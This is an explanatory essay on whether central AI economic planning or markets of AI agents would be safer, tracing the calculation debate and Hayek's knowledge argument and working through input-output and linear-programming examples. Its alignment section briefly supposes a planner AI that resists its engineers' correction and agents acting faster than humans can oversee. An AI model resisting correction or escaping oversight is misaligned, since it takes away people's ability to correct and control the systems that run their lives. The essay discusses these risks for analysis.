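# Central AI planning or markets of AI agents: which is safer?

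## Planners, markets of AI agents and the calculation debate

Every economy has to settle what to produce, which materials to use, and who gets the result. In a market economy, owners buy and sell at prices that move with supply and demand, while in a planned economy an authority issues instructions. A few powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems could write those instructions for much of an economy, or a very large number of AI systems could buy and sell for people and firms. Researchers who ask which would do less harm draw on the calculation debate, a dispute among economists that began in 1920 over whether an economy can run rationally without markets.

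### One region, two arrangements

A hypothetical region has a wind farm, two gas-fired power stations, a hospital, a steelworks, half a million homes and several data centres that rent out computing power. One winter evening the wind drops, leaving 1,000 megawatts for users who want 1,150. The steelworks could let a furnace idle, homes could go colder, or the data centres could postpone some of their work. If the data centres cut back, they would have to choose whether to delay a weather forecast, a drug company's simulations or a film studio's rendering.

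Under central planning, one AI system decides all of this. It reads the meters, forecasts demand for the night, and weighs the competing uses by whatever objective its operators gave it. It then orders one furnace off until nine, cuts the largest data centre to 60 per cent of its usual load, and puts the weather forecast ahead of the film. A *central planner* here means one decision-making system, or a very few, that decides who produces and receives what across many people or firms.

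In a *market of agents*, nobody sends such orders. Instead, many AI agents with different owners or goals trade, bid and contract with each other. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, selling or negotiating, for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. Here every household, factory and data centre has one. As the wind drops, the price of power rises. The film studio's agent works out that the rendering can wait until morning. The steelworks' agent sells the power it bought yesterday, because that power is now worth more than the steel. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an everyday example in which two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more.

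Real power grids and economies combine planners' orders with market bids. Considering pure planning and pure markets separately is useful because it shows which feature of a mixed system causes which harm.

### Four things to count

A planner differs from a market only in the number of parties that hold final authority, meaning that they can set the goals, overrule a decision or walk away. Calling the planner "one AI" and the market "many AIs" confuses this number with three others: how many companies build AI, how many distinct models exist (a model is the trained program on which agents run) and how many agents act.

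A thousand agents can all work for one planner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that writes a financial report: one assigns the jobs, a second finds the company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trend, and the first combines the results. The four agents have a single line of command. Prices inside a system do not make it a market in the relevant sense either. *Economy of Minds* (2026) presents a population of agents that bid at auction for the right to act, pay one another, and grow richer or poorer depending on how the task turns out. The method raised a mathematical reasoning score from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, but all the agents work on the same task for the same final reward. The region's planner could hold such auctions among its thousand agents and still be one planner, because whoever sets the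 reward decides the goal of the bidding.

The opposite case is just as possible. Half a million household agents, each with its own principal, might all run on one model from one company. Authority would then be widely spread, but the agents would form a *monoculture*, in which many agents run on the same or similar models and so err together. A monoculture also has an attraction, because *Distributional AGI Safety* expects copies of one model to coordinate more easily and to be less at odds with each other. But it makes the number of separate authorities less certain. If the company can change how every household's agent behaves with one overnight update that the households cannot refuse, the region may in practice have close to one principal rather than half a million.

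Competition among AI companies can still lead to central planning. If five companies competed for the contract to run the region's power, the winner's system would be a central planner. A government ministry could run such a planner, but so could a cloud company that had bought the data centres and then the power stations that supply them.

### The calculation debate, 1920 to 1945

The economists who began the dispute had governments in mind. Otto Neurath, who ran an office for central economic planning in Munich in 1918 and 1919, held that an administration could plan production "in kind", in tonnes and hours, without money. The reply came from Ludwig von Mises, an economist at the Austrian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, who side with Mises, set out the argument in three steps:

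1. Without private ownership of the means of production, there is no market for them.
2. Without such a market, no prices arise that reflect how scarce they are.
3. Without such prices, nobody can calculate which way of producing something is worth its cost.

The argument concerns capital goods, the machines, steel and coal used to make other things. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) allowed that a socialist state could leave consumer goods to exchange. People would swap their coupons, perhaps one cigar for five cigarettes, and the administration could learn from the swaps what they wanted. It would still not know the cheapest way to provide it. One of his examples, the choice between using a watercourse to generate electricity and extending a coal mine, closely fits the imagined region. Another was a new railway, which would save on transport but use labour,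 iron, coal and machinery. Unless all of these have prices in a common unit, the state cannot compare the saving with the cost. Mises wrote that it would decide anyway, on "vague estimates".

Mises also acknowledged two limits to his argument that matter for AI. First, an economy in which nothing ever changed could do without calculation, though he thought no such economy could exist. Second, money leaves some things out. A calculation of whether a waterworks will be profitable can't include the beauty of a waterfall it may spoil, except through effects such as lost tourism. Economists now call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. Mises did not think this omission was a serious defect, since people could consider the waterfall's beauty themselves alongside the financial calculation. It is less clear that they would have time to do so in a fast market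 of AI agents.

The best-known socialist answer came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange in 1936 and 1937. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that a system of equations could describe the balance of supply and demand in a socialist economy. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. Lange proposed to find the solution by trial and error. The state would own the factories, while people chose their purchases and their jobs freely. A planning board would announce prices for capital goods. Managers would take those prices as given, use the cheapest combination of inputs, and produce up to the point where one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower those of goods in surplus, repeating this until supply matched demand. In a later essay, *The Computer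 and the Market*, Lange admitted that he had simply assumed this process would reach a balance.

Lange's board would count as a central planner if systems are classified by their number of authorities, even though it uses prices. In the imagined region, the board alone would set a price for each hour's power, and it would correct the price after observing the shortfall.

Many economists of the time thought Lange had won. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, a student in the 1930s, recalled that view in a 1990 article where he conceded that Mises had been right about the Soviet system. Boettke and colleagues report that the question has since reopened.

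*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) had meanwhile changed the terms of the dispute. It argued that all economic activity involves planning, and that the disagreement is over whether one authority should plan for the whole system or many people should plan separately. Hayek held that the facts a central authority would need are always scattered among many people, such as those who know of an idle machine or a half-empty ship. When tin grows scarce, its price rises and its users economise without having to know why. Between central planning and competition Hayek placed a "halfway house" that few people like when they see it, in which planning is handed to organised industries, in other words monopoly. The cloud company that owned the region's power stations would be an example.

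Three problems recur throughout the dispute, and participants often answered an objection about one with a reply about another. The *knowledge* problem is whether the facts can reach whoever decides. The *computation* problem is whether anyone can work out a good plan, or good prices, from the facts in time. The *incentive* problem is whether those who hold the facts will report them honestly, and whether those who carry out the decisions will do it well. Mises discussed incentives as early as 1920, in a section on managers of nationalised firms who had no owner's stake in the result.

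### Why AI reopens the question

Lange lived to see electronic computers and thought they had settled the argument. In *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. That answers the computational objection but not Hayek's 1945 objection, because a computer needs the facts before it can start. AI systems might weaken that objection too, since they can take in text, images and conversation as well as statistics, and as agents they can act on what they find.

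In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu discussed two challenges to Hayek. The first is the hope that AI could gather and process enough information for planners to outdo markets. Acemoglu thought this superficial, because Hayek had cared as much about adapting to change and creating new information as about processing existing information. He added that even a planner that could do all the calculations would concentrate power dangerously. He took the second challenge more seriously, which is that AI may centralise information even if markets remain. A few large companies led the technology, and he found it easy to imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He still wanted decentralisation but suspected that it would now require regulation, whereas for decades people had used Hayek to argue against regulation.

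Acemoglu was writing about models that supply information, but agents may also do the buying. Mises and Hayek trusted prices because the people who bid knew what they wanted. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent shopping for someone knows only imperfectly what that person wants. In a large market, where no single buyer moves the price, these errors cancel out if they are independent and not skewed in one direction. If the agents share a bias, or a third party manipulates them, prices can fail to reflect what people want. So AI may weaken both the old case against planners and the old case for markets. Boettke and colleagues disagree about the planners because they think the calculation problem remains insoluble even with AI.

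Fernández Salguero (2026) complains in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that writers often judge one institution by a theorem about its ideal form and the other by a historical failure. This habit comes from the old calculation debate, and it is more tempting with AI because neither central AI planning nor a market of AI agents yet exists at the scale of an economy. An idealized version of either, with a perfectly obedient planner or perfectly faithful agents, will beat any realistic version of the other.

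### Alignment and three kinds of harm

An AI system's obedience or faithfulness is part of its *alignment*, the degree to which it pursues what its principals, or people at large, want. Hadfield and Koh explain that alignment is difficult because no designer can write down everything an AI system should and should not do, just as no employment contract covers every situation. Training then produces a system that is good at pursuing some goal, but no one is sure which goal it is.

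An agent can meet one half of the definition and fail the other. The steelworks' agent, for example, might buy up power before the wind drops to resell it at the evening price rather than to make steel, and this may be exactly what its owner wants. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) therefore extends the term from single agents to "economic alignment", which requires that agents also help to keep the market stable and protect human welfare. A planner can have the same problem, since its principal may be a ministry or a company whose aims the region's inhabitants do not share.

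Poor alignment can lead to any of three harms, and so can other causes.

*Misallocation* means that resources go to less valuable uses when more valuable ones are available. For example, the film gets its computing time while the drug company's more valuable simulations wait. Which use is more valuable depends on how value is measured. A market measures it by what principals are able and willing to pay, and a planner by whatever its objective contains. A rich household heating its pool can therefore outbid a poor household heating its home, even when the auction works correctly.

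*Emergent failure* is harm that no single part of a system intended and that arises from how the parts interact. For example, every household's agent might reasonably wait to charge the car until the price falls at midnight, and the combined surge might then knock out the power line. In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar*, firms that could see more of their competitors' prices undercut each other more and left the market worse off, though each was only optimising on better information. A central planner can also fail this way, particularly if it uses many agents.

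*Loss of human control* means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop the systems that decide what happens to them. With a planner, the region's engineers might find that the system resists correction, or that nobody remembers how to run the grid without it. In a market, there may be no one to appeal to. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible, and that no single party may be able to see the state of the whole market.

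Economists in the calculation debate mostly argued about misallocation, but an arrangement can allocate resources well and still be unsafe. Acemoglu recalls the famine of the early 1930s, which by his figure killed five million Ukrainians. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, rather than failing to compute the right allocation. Better calculation toward that aim would have made the famine worse. A wasteful arrangement can also be fairly safe. Suppose that the region's auction loses a twentieth of the value of its power every evening, but any town can withdraw its agents and engineers can take over the grid by hand within minutes. Many people would accept the loss in order to keep those options. They would be less willing if the hospital bore the loss, because misallocation there kills people even while everyone remains formally in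 control.

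## Knowledge: what a planner must learn and what prices carry

A planner whose objective puts the hospital first still has to know what the hospital needs on a given evening. The electricity meter measures only the building's total draw, so the planner can't tell from it that a backup generator failed its test on Tuesday or that the laundry could wait until morning. The engineer who ran the test and the laundry manager each know one of these facts, but neither has much reason to think that the grid's computer needs it.

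### Hayek's argument in full

Hayek began his 1945 essay by conceding to the planners that if someone had all the relevant information about wants and means, finding the best use of everything would be a matter of logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best plan, any two goods must trade off at the same rate in every use. Suppose the steelworks would give up a megawatt-hour of electricity for ten units of gas, while the hospital would give up twenty units of gas to get one. A swap at fifteen would leave both better off, so a plan that leaves their rates different can be improved.

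To find that swap, a planner has to know both rates, and Hayek argued that no single mind ever has such facts for a whole society. He allowed that a panel of experts might have the scientific knowledge of the day, but he was concerned with more ordinary knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". An estate agent, for example, may know little except which opportunities exist this week. A firm that knows of surplus stock somewhere can draw on it when deliveries stop.

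Such facts soon go out of date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change, and that production keeps going because supplier B steps in at once when supplier A fails to deliver. Statistics leave out most of this. To compile them for a central office, somebody has to group together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

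The person on the spot has a different gap in her knowledge. The manager of the steelworks knows her furnaces, but not the hospital's generator or the wind forecast. Prices fill this gap. In Hayek's example, a rise in the price of tin affects the users of tin, then the makers of substitutes, then the makers of substitutes for those. Each needs to know only how scarce tin has become compared with the other things she uses. Hayek likened her to an engineer watching a few dials. He granted that the resulting adjustments are imperfect and that the system works less well when prices are slow to move. He also thought that even a single mind with all the data would need to give each resource a number like a price, or it would have to solve the whole problem again after every small change.

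In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), Hayek added that much of what people know at work consists of skills they could not recite in detail or report to a government agency. Economists now call this *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but cannot easily put into words or data. One example is a furnace operator's ability to hear that something is wrong with the lining.

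### What AI can record and predict

Hayek's argument contains a weaker and a stronger claim, and AI affects them very differently. The weaker claim is that the facts a planner needs exist but are hard to collect. The stronger claim is that some of those facts exist only because people trade, so a planner who stopped the trading could not collect those facts at all.

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is eroding the basis of the weaker claim. AI systems can read archives and operating records that nobody had time to read. They can learn tacit know-how from transcripts and eye-movement recordings of skilled people. They also find patterns that no person could list, for example in fraud detection. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think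 that Walmart's analysts at headquarters, with detailed data from every till, can now know more than the shopkeeper.

Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields ran software at headquarters that determined when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that shop managers were responsible for carrying out the plan, not making it. In 1991 Walmart introduced a system that automatically generated restocking orders for each store.

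The point about statistics has aged worse than anything else in the 1945 essay. A planner that can store every item with its own location and condition no longer has to lump unlike things together. The region's planner could keep a separate record for each boiler, and it could learn of the laundry manager's spare hours if she had mentioned them in an email.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conceded in 2025 that language models had trouble with facts that seldom appear in their training data, and that people were still better at rare medical diagnoses, but they expected both gaps to shrink. A local controller can also sometimes react before a signal has travelled to the centre and back. The AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Café Hayek, is more doubtful. It attributed the failure of central planning to the nature of productive knowledge, "tacit, local, fleeting", and not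 to any shortage of intelligence. But fleeting knowledge is a problem of speed, and local knowledge is partly a problem of sensors. The weaker claim now looks like a question of cost, and the answer is different for boilers than for what a furnace operator can tell by ear.

### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a small model of what happens if local knowledge can be transferred. It has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café franchise and the people who run two of its cafés. Either the headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own. All three decide how much effort to invest, such as the hours a manager spends learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort in advance, so each party decides how much to invest based on the share of the proceeds it expects to receive. The shares are set by the Shapley value,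 a rule from game theory that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined the group. The two managers cannot form a group without headquarters.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the yield of an extra unit of effort when headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by the yield when it has only one. It is at least 1. The local autonomy, α, is the yield of a manager's extra effort when she works alone with her own café, divided by the yield when she also works with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

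Call this last yield 1. Under the Shapley rule, a manager's incentive to invest includes one-sixth of what her effort adds in partnership with headquarters and one-half of what it adds when she is alone. (It also includes a third of what her effort adds when all three work together, but that part is the same whoever owns the cafés.)

- If headquarters owns both cafés, the partnership yields λ and she has nothing to work with alone, so her incentive is λ/6.
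- If she owns her café, the partnership yields 1 and working alone yields α, so her incentive is 1/6 + α/2.

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or in other words when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns everything, so central ownership produces the larger surplus whenever this condition holds. With α = 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, so coordination has to raise the yield of effort by more than 60 per cent. The required gain ranges from any increase at all, if a manager can achieve nothing alone, to more than a quadrupling of the yield, if she loses nothing by working alone. Central ownership can still produce the larger surplus below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

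Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that each manager has local knowledge she cannot pass on, and that her café is worthless without it. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with only one manager the other café stands idle. The value of that partnership therefore no longer includes the multiplier λ, and the manager's incentive under central ownership falls from λ/6 to 1/6. If she owns her café, her incentive is still 1/6 + α/2. Headquarters' incentive is now the same under either arrangement, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

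In the model, AI removes this assumption. Once a system has recorded what the manager knows, headquarters can own the café and the knowledge together, so the multiplier and the inequality apply again. A second version of the model has many managers and a headquarters that can process only some of the cafés. With a hundred managers and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can process all the cafés and about 2.4 if it can process half, so greater computing capacity also favours the centre.

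The algebra cannot show that AI makes knowledge transferable; that takes evidence like the Walmart case. The model also has no market prices from which a manager or headquarters could learn, so it tests only the weaker claim. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are similarly limited as evidence about a whole economy, because both bought flour or stock from outside suppliers and sold against rivals, so their planners could always look up prices.

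In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts the mechanism but thinks it can also move knowledge away from the center. He points out that tacit knowledge is often held at headquarters. A franchise's head office knows how to market and manage suppliers, while a manual already covers many of the café's decisions. If AI can extract knowledge from people, it can give the head office's knowledge to the café owner, who could then forecast demand and manage stock alone. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. In a footnote, he also mentions "quibbles" about drawing sweeping conclusions on Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm.

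In the model's notation, Goldfarb predicts a rise in α. If AI raised it from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ would go from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention the outward flow, but they expect headquarters to keep its advantage wherever local decisions depend heavily on each other. Their evidence includes American retailing, where the four largest firms' share has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of that rise came before current AI, so it is weak evidence about whether AI will raise α or λ faster. The answer probably differs by industry. Electricity is close to the best case for a headquarters, because supply and demand have to match at every moment over the same wires. A headquarters has less of an advantage in film rendering, which a studio can reschedule without consulting anyone.

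### Prices that exist only because people trade

The stronger claim was publicly disputed in 2026. In August Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, suggested that commentators who expect AI to intensify capitalism may be showing a failure of imagination. In an extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), published by INDEP, a network of advocates of democratic economic planning, he proposed that AI could instead be the "handmaid" of the planned economy that people dreamt of in the twentieth century. He imagined a super-AI with the data that our devices record about every transaction, and wrote that it "would surely bury Hayek". It might even do without prices, by predicting directly who wants what and who can produce it at what cost.

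The economist Craig Pirrong replied in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on his blog Streetwise Professor. Much of the reply restates the weaker claim. AI might predict which car he would like, Pirrong wrote, but his preference between leisure and consumption is internal and may change from day to day. In production, a machine breaks or someone works out how to use it better, and people learn much of this only by doing the work. Firms also struggle to find out what their own employees know, partly because employees may prefer not to tell them. He added that AI is limited to the history it was trained on. This is less convincing, because AI systems can now look up current data as they work.

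Pirrong's better objection is that an AI that allocates resources would never get the data it needs. Buyers reveal something about their preferences when they choose how much to take at a given price, and sellers reveal something about their costs when they choose how much to supply. Sandbu's AI would learn from millions of such choices, but Pirrong argued that those transactions never take place if AI allocates the resources.

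Suppose the region's planner has studied several winters of bidding and knows what the steelworks used to pay for evening power. It then abolishes the bidding and allocates power by order. The next winter, the steelworks takes on a new product that needs more heat. The planner can still measure how much power the steelworks uses, but that figure is now just the amount the planner allotted. Its only data on what people would choose come from the old bidding, and they become more out of date every month.

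A planner could avoid some of this by letting households keep choosing among consumer goods, as Mises and Lange both assumed they would, and watching what they buy. It would still lack values for machines and steel. Joseph Schumpeter thought that consumers, in valuing final goods, also value whatever went into making them. Hayek answered that an input's value also depends on the conditions of its supply, and that the inference works only for a mind that already has all these facts. That answer relies on the weaker claim, because a planner with sensors in every mine would come closer to having the facts than any ministry did in 1945. The planner could also run experiments, such as offering some households a payment to turn the heating down and seeing who accepts. That would work, but it amounts to letting people trade again, with the planner as the only other party.

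Pirrong describes how regional grid operators in much of the United States run electricity auctions. Sellers offer power and buyers bid for it, by location and for intervals as short as five minutes, and an algorithm then works out which power stations should run. Pirrong sees a resemblance to Lange's scheme. Unlike in Sandbu's proposal, the owner of a power station puts what she knows about it into her offer and revises the offer when that changes. The objection about vanishing prices therefore applies much more strongly to a planner that replaces bidding with prediction than to one that only does the arithmetic on other people's bids.

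The Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) makes a different objection, which goes back to Mises. The economist Saifedean Ammous regards Hayek's talk of knowledge as a distraction. He argues that no amount of data lets anyone calculate profit and loss on capital that nobody owns, because no one gains when a plan succeeds or loses when it fails. He thinks this is why Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people while socialism failed in Estonia. Better AI would not answer this objection, but the objection is largely about who bears the loss from a mistake, so it concerns incentives more than what a planner can know.

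### Discovering what people might want

All the goods in these examples already exist. Hayek complained in 1968 that textbook theory starts from a given stock of scarce goods, when "which things are goods" is one of the facts that people have to discover through competition. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, separates the two achievements that market liberals credit to competition: using knowledge already dispersed through society and creating new knowledge through innovation. An economy could do well at one and badly at the other.

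The Dutch pension investor APG pressed this point against Sandbu in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026). APG grants that AI may be able to work out how many trousers and shoes people need and who can make them most efficiently. But consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006. Apple gambled on one, and nobody knew how much demand there was until afterwards. APG accepts that AI can experiment too, but asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures deserve a second chance.

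That question would remain even if the planner were far more inventive than any entrepreneur. APG mentions that AI has solved mathematical problems that had stumped researchers for decades. But a proof can be checked as soon as it is written, while finding out whether people will pay for a new device requires making some and offering them for sale. It therefore matters how many parties can approve a trial. If the region's planner turns an inventor away, she has nowhere else to go. In a market of agents she can try another investor, although she may well get the same answer if every investor's agent runs on the same model.

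This kind of discovery is expensive in a market because most new ventures fail, and Hayek called the cost considerable. He conceded that an economy could produce more than a market does if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available at one point and "could be entered into a computer". He defended markets on the grounds that nobody knew how to do that, and that they should be compared with other methods actually available. That standard is reasonable, but it means his conclusion may need revising whenever a new method appears. The philosopher Emanuele Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024), suggests that AI has revived the debate because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

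Hayek also argued that competition is useful only where nobody knows the relevant facts beforehand, so no experiment can measure how many of them competition found. A simulated economy in which the researcher knows the right answer can test how well a planner or a market allocates known goods, but not how well either would discover a new product such as the iPhone.

### Prices made by agents that people cannot understand

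The case for prices assumes that they come from people acting on what they know, but in a market of agents, AI systems would do most of the bidding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole meeting in August 2026, considers what that might do to prices. Economists have long studied *asymmetric information*, in which one party knows something that the other does not. The seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is worn and the buyer doesn't, but both know what a gearbox is. Brunnermeier (2026) describes a deeper problem that he calls *asymmetric understanding*. An AI agent may decide by a rule that its human counterparty cannot express in any concepts she has, while the agent can learn how she thinks and responds.

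This matters for prices because people often use them to infer what traders know. If the price of power jumps at four in the afternoon, an observer who knows roughly what traders want can infer that someone has seen a worse wind forecast. Brunnermeier's slides treat the price as a function of the traders' information. When the traders' rules are opaque, it becomes hard to work back from the price to that information. He also expects arbitrage, which normally corrects mispricing, to stabilise prices less.

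Hayek's tin user, however, used less tin because it cost more, without needing to know why the price had risen. If agents' bids reflect real scarcity, she will still do the right thing even when nobody understands the agents. But some decisions depend on the cause. A steelworks deciding whether to build its own gas turbine, to run for twenty years, has to know whether evening prices are high because there is too little wind or because of some quirk in how agents bid. Worse, if a quirk is moving the price, thousands of users will economise on something that is not scarce, and they won't be able to tell from the price alone. Sandbu's planner would be no better off, since it would be learning from the same prices.

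Prices could also lose information even if every market participant is comprehensible. Huang and You (2026) suggest that AI makes short-term information easier for investment funds to process, which may draw their managers' attention away from long-term analysis. Share prices would then reflect near-term earnings more and long-term prospects less. Firms learn from share prices when they decide what to build, so the loss would affect firms outside finance too.

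Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario worth preparing for, though he thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. His discussant at Jackson Hole, the Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan, doubted that it would be a new kind of problem. In his *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, he asked whether humans are any easier to explain than AI, and whether people on both sides of the contest would have AI. A bank with its own capable models might well make sense of an odd price, but a household whose only guide to the market is the agent bidding for it would have to trust that agent's explanation.

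## Computation: working out a plan and finding market prices

Even if the region's planner had every fact it needed about each boiler, furnace and data centre, it would still have to turn those facts into orders that fit together. Steelmaking uses electricity and power stations use steel, so ordering more of one changes how much of the other the region must make. This is the computation problem, which Lange thought computers had settled. A market has its own version, because its traders have to find prices that match supply to demand.

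### Balancing two industries

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the standard method in the 1930s. His input-output table lists how much of each good goes into making one unit of every other good. Take an economy with two industries, electricity and steel. One unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of electricity and 0.4 of steel, and one unit of steel uses up 0.3 units of electricity and 0.1 of steel. Households want 10 units of each. If *e* and *s* are the total amounts to produce, then

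*e* = 0.2*e* + 0.3*s* + 10

*s* = 0.4*e* + 0.1*s* + 10.

The solution is 20 units of electricity and 20 units of steel. Of the electricity, the power stations use 4 units, the steelworks use 6 and households get 10. Of the steel, the power stations use 8 units, the steelworks use 2 and households get 10.

For any number of goods, let A be the table of inputs, with rows (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1) here. Let *d* be the list of what households want and *x* the list of total outputs. Then *x* = A*x* + *d*, which rearranges to

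*x* = (I − A)⁻¹*d*,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In the example the inverse has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.67, 1.33). Its second column gives the full cost of one more unit of steel for households: half a unit of electricity and one and a third units of steel, counting everything used along the way.

A planner can reach the same answer without inverting a matrix. It starts by ordering the 10 units of each good that households want. Making those uses up 5 of each, so it orders 5 more, and making those uses up 2.5. The running total for each good goes from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and reaches 19.99 after ten rounds of extra orders. The method works as long as the extra orders keep shrinking, which they do in any economy that can produce more than it uses up.

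### Choosing a plan and getting prices from it

Leontief's table has one recipe for each good and no limits on capacity, so it leaves nothing to choose. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich faced a problem that did involve choices in 1938, when a plywood trust asked him how to divide different kinds of timber among its machines. He solved it with an early form of *linear programming*, which maximizes a weighted total within a set of limits. "Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles what it uses and what it yields.

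One evening the region's planner has 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and 80 hours of technicians' time to allocate. A batch of steel takes two megawatt-hours and one hour. A batch of computing takes one megawatt-hour and two hours. The planner's objective gives 50 points for a batch of steel and 40 for a batch of computing. With *s* batches of steel and *c* of computing, neither of them negative, the problem is to

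maximise 50*s* + 40*c*

subject to 2*s* + *c* ≤ 100 and *s* + 2*c* ≤ 80.

The best plan is 40 batches of steel and 20 of computing, which uses up both resources and scores 2,800 points. With one more megawatt-hour of electricity, the planner could make two-thirds of a batch more steel and a third of a batch less computing, gaining 20 points. This gain is the *shadow price* of electricity, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, found by solving the planning problem. The same calculation gives 10 points for one more hour of technicians' time.

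At these prices, a batch of either product costs exactly what it is worth: 2 × 20 + 10 = 50 points for steel, and 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 points for computing. Someone with an idea for a third product could test it without seeing the rest of the plan. A batch that needed one megawatt-hour and one hour would cost 30 points, so it would be worth making only if it scored more than 30.

Kantorovich's result weakens Mises's argument, because the calculation here produces prices that reflect scarcity without any market for capital goods. But those prices depend on the points the planner's operators assign. If the operators raised the score for computing from 40 to 70, the best plan would stay the same, yet the shadow price of electricity would fall from 20 to 10 and that of technicians' time would rise from 10 to 30.

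Unlike the plywood trust, a whole society usually does not know what it wants to maximise. In his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that people want conflicting things, so choosing the planner's objective is a political question that no algorithm can settle. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper likewise expect whoever governs the economy to set the objective, and they conclude that a capable AI planner's success would depend more on the choice of goals than on computing. A market needs no stated objective, but it has an implicit one because it weighs people's wants by their ability to pay.

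### How large a plan a computer can handle

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers could already balance an entire economy. An input-output table for ten million products has a hundred trillion cells, and solving it by the textbook method takes on the order of 10²¹ steps. But nearly all the cells are zero, because each product directly uses only a few of the others. Cockshott and Cottrell proposed storing only the nonzero inputs and improving an approximate solution in repeated rounds. They estimated that a supercomputer of the time would need minutes to do this.

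That estimate has held up well. With a hundred direct inputs per product and fifty rounds, the calculation takes about 50 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can now do in about a minute. Fernández Salguero ran ninety rounds for 2,600 sectors in eight milliseconds, though each sector in that table bought from only 1.3 others on average.

Even with recent advances in mathematics, inverting a full table would take more steps than balancing in rounds. Inverting a table is about as hard as multiplying two tables of the same size. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, reports that in October OpenAI found a multiplication method whose steps grow as the size of the table to the power 2.25. In November OpenAI proved that this power is optimal for arithmetic circuits. For ten million products, the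 method takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps, still a hundred thousand times more than balancing in rounds.

Shalizi's objection about scale concerns the harder job of choosing the best plan. He used a guarantee for linear programming in which the solving time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. He generously assumed that a computer could solve a plan with 12 million variables, an estimate of the number of products in the Soviet economy, in one second. A real plan also has to distinguish goods by place, date and quality, which might multiply the variables by a thousand. The time would then grow by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, from one second to about a thousand years.

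This forecast depends almost entirely on the exponent. With 2.5 in place of 3.5, the thousand years shrink to one year. If time grew only in proportion to size, the answer would take 17 minutes. The exponent of 3.5 comes from a worst-case guarantee, and ordinary problems are usually much easier. *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, 2026) describes the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, as much faster than theory can explain. A planner could also settle for a nearly optimal plan. So Shalizi's thousand years is too pessimistic as a prediction, although good results on today's industrial problems don't guarantee good results on one with 12 billion variables. The planner also can't easily split the problem up. As Gmeiner and Harper point out, different supply chains use the same raw materials, so the planner has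 to optimise them together.

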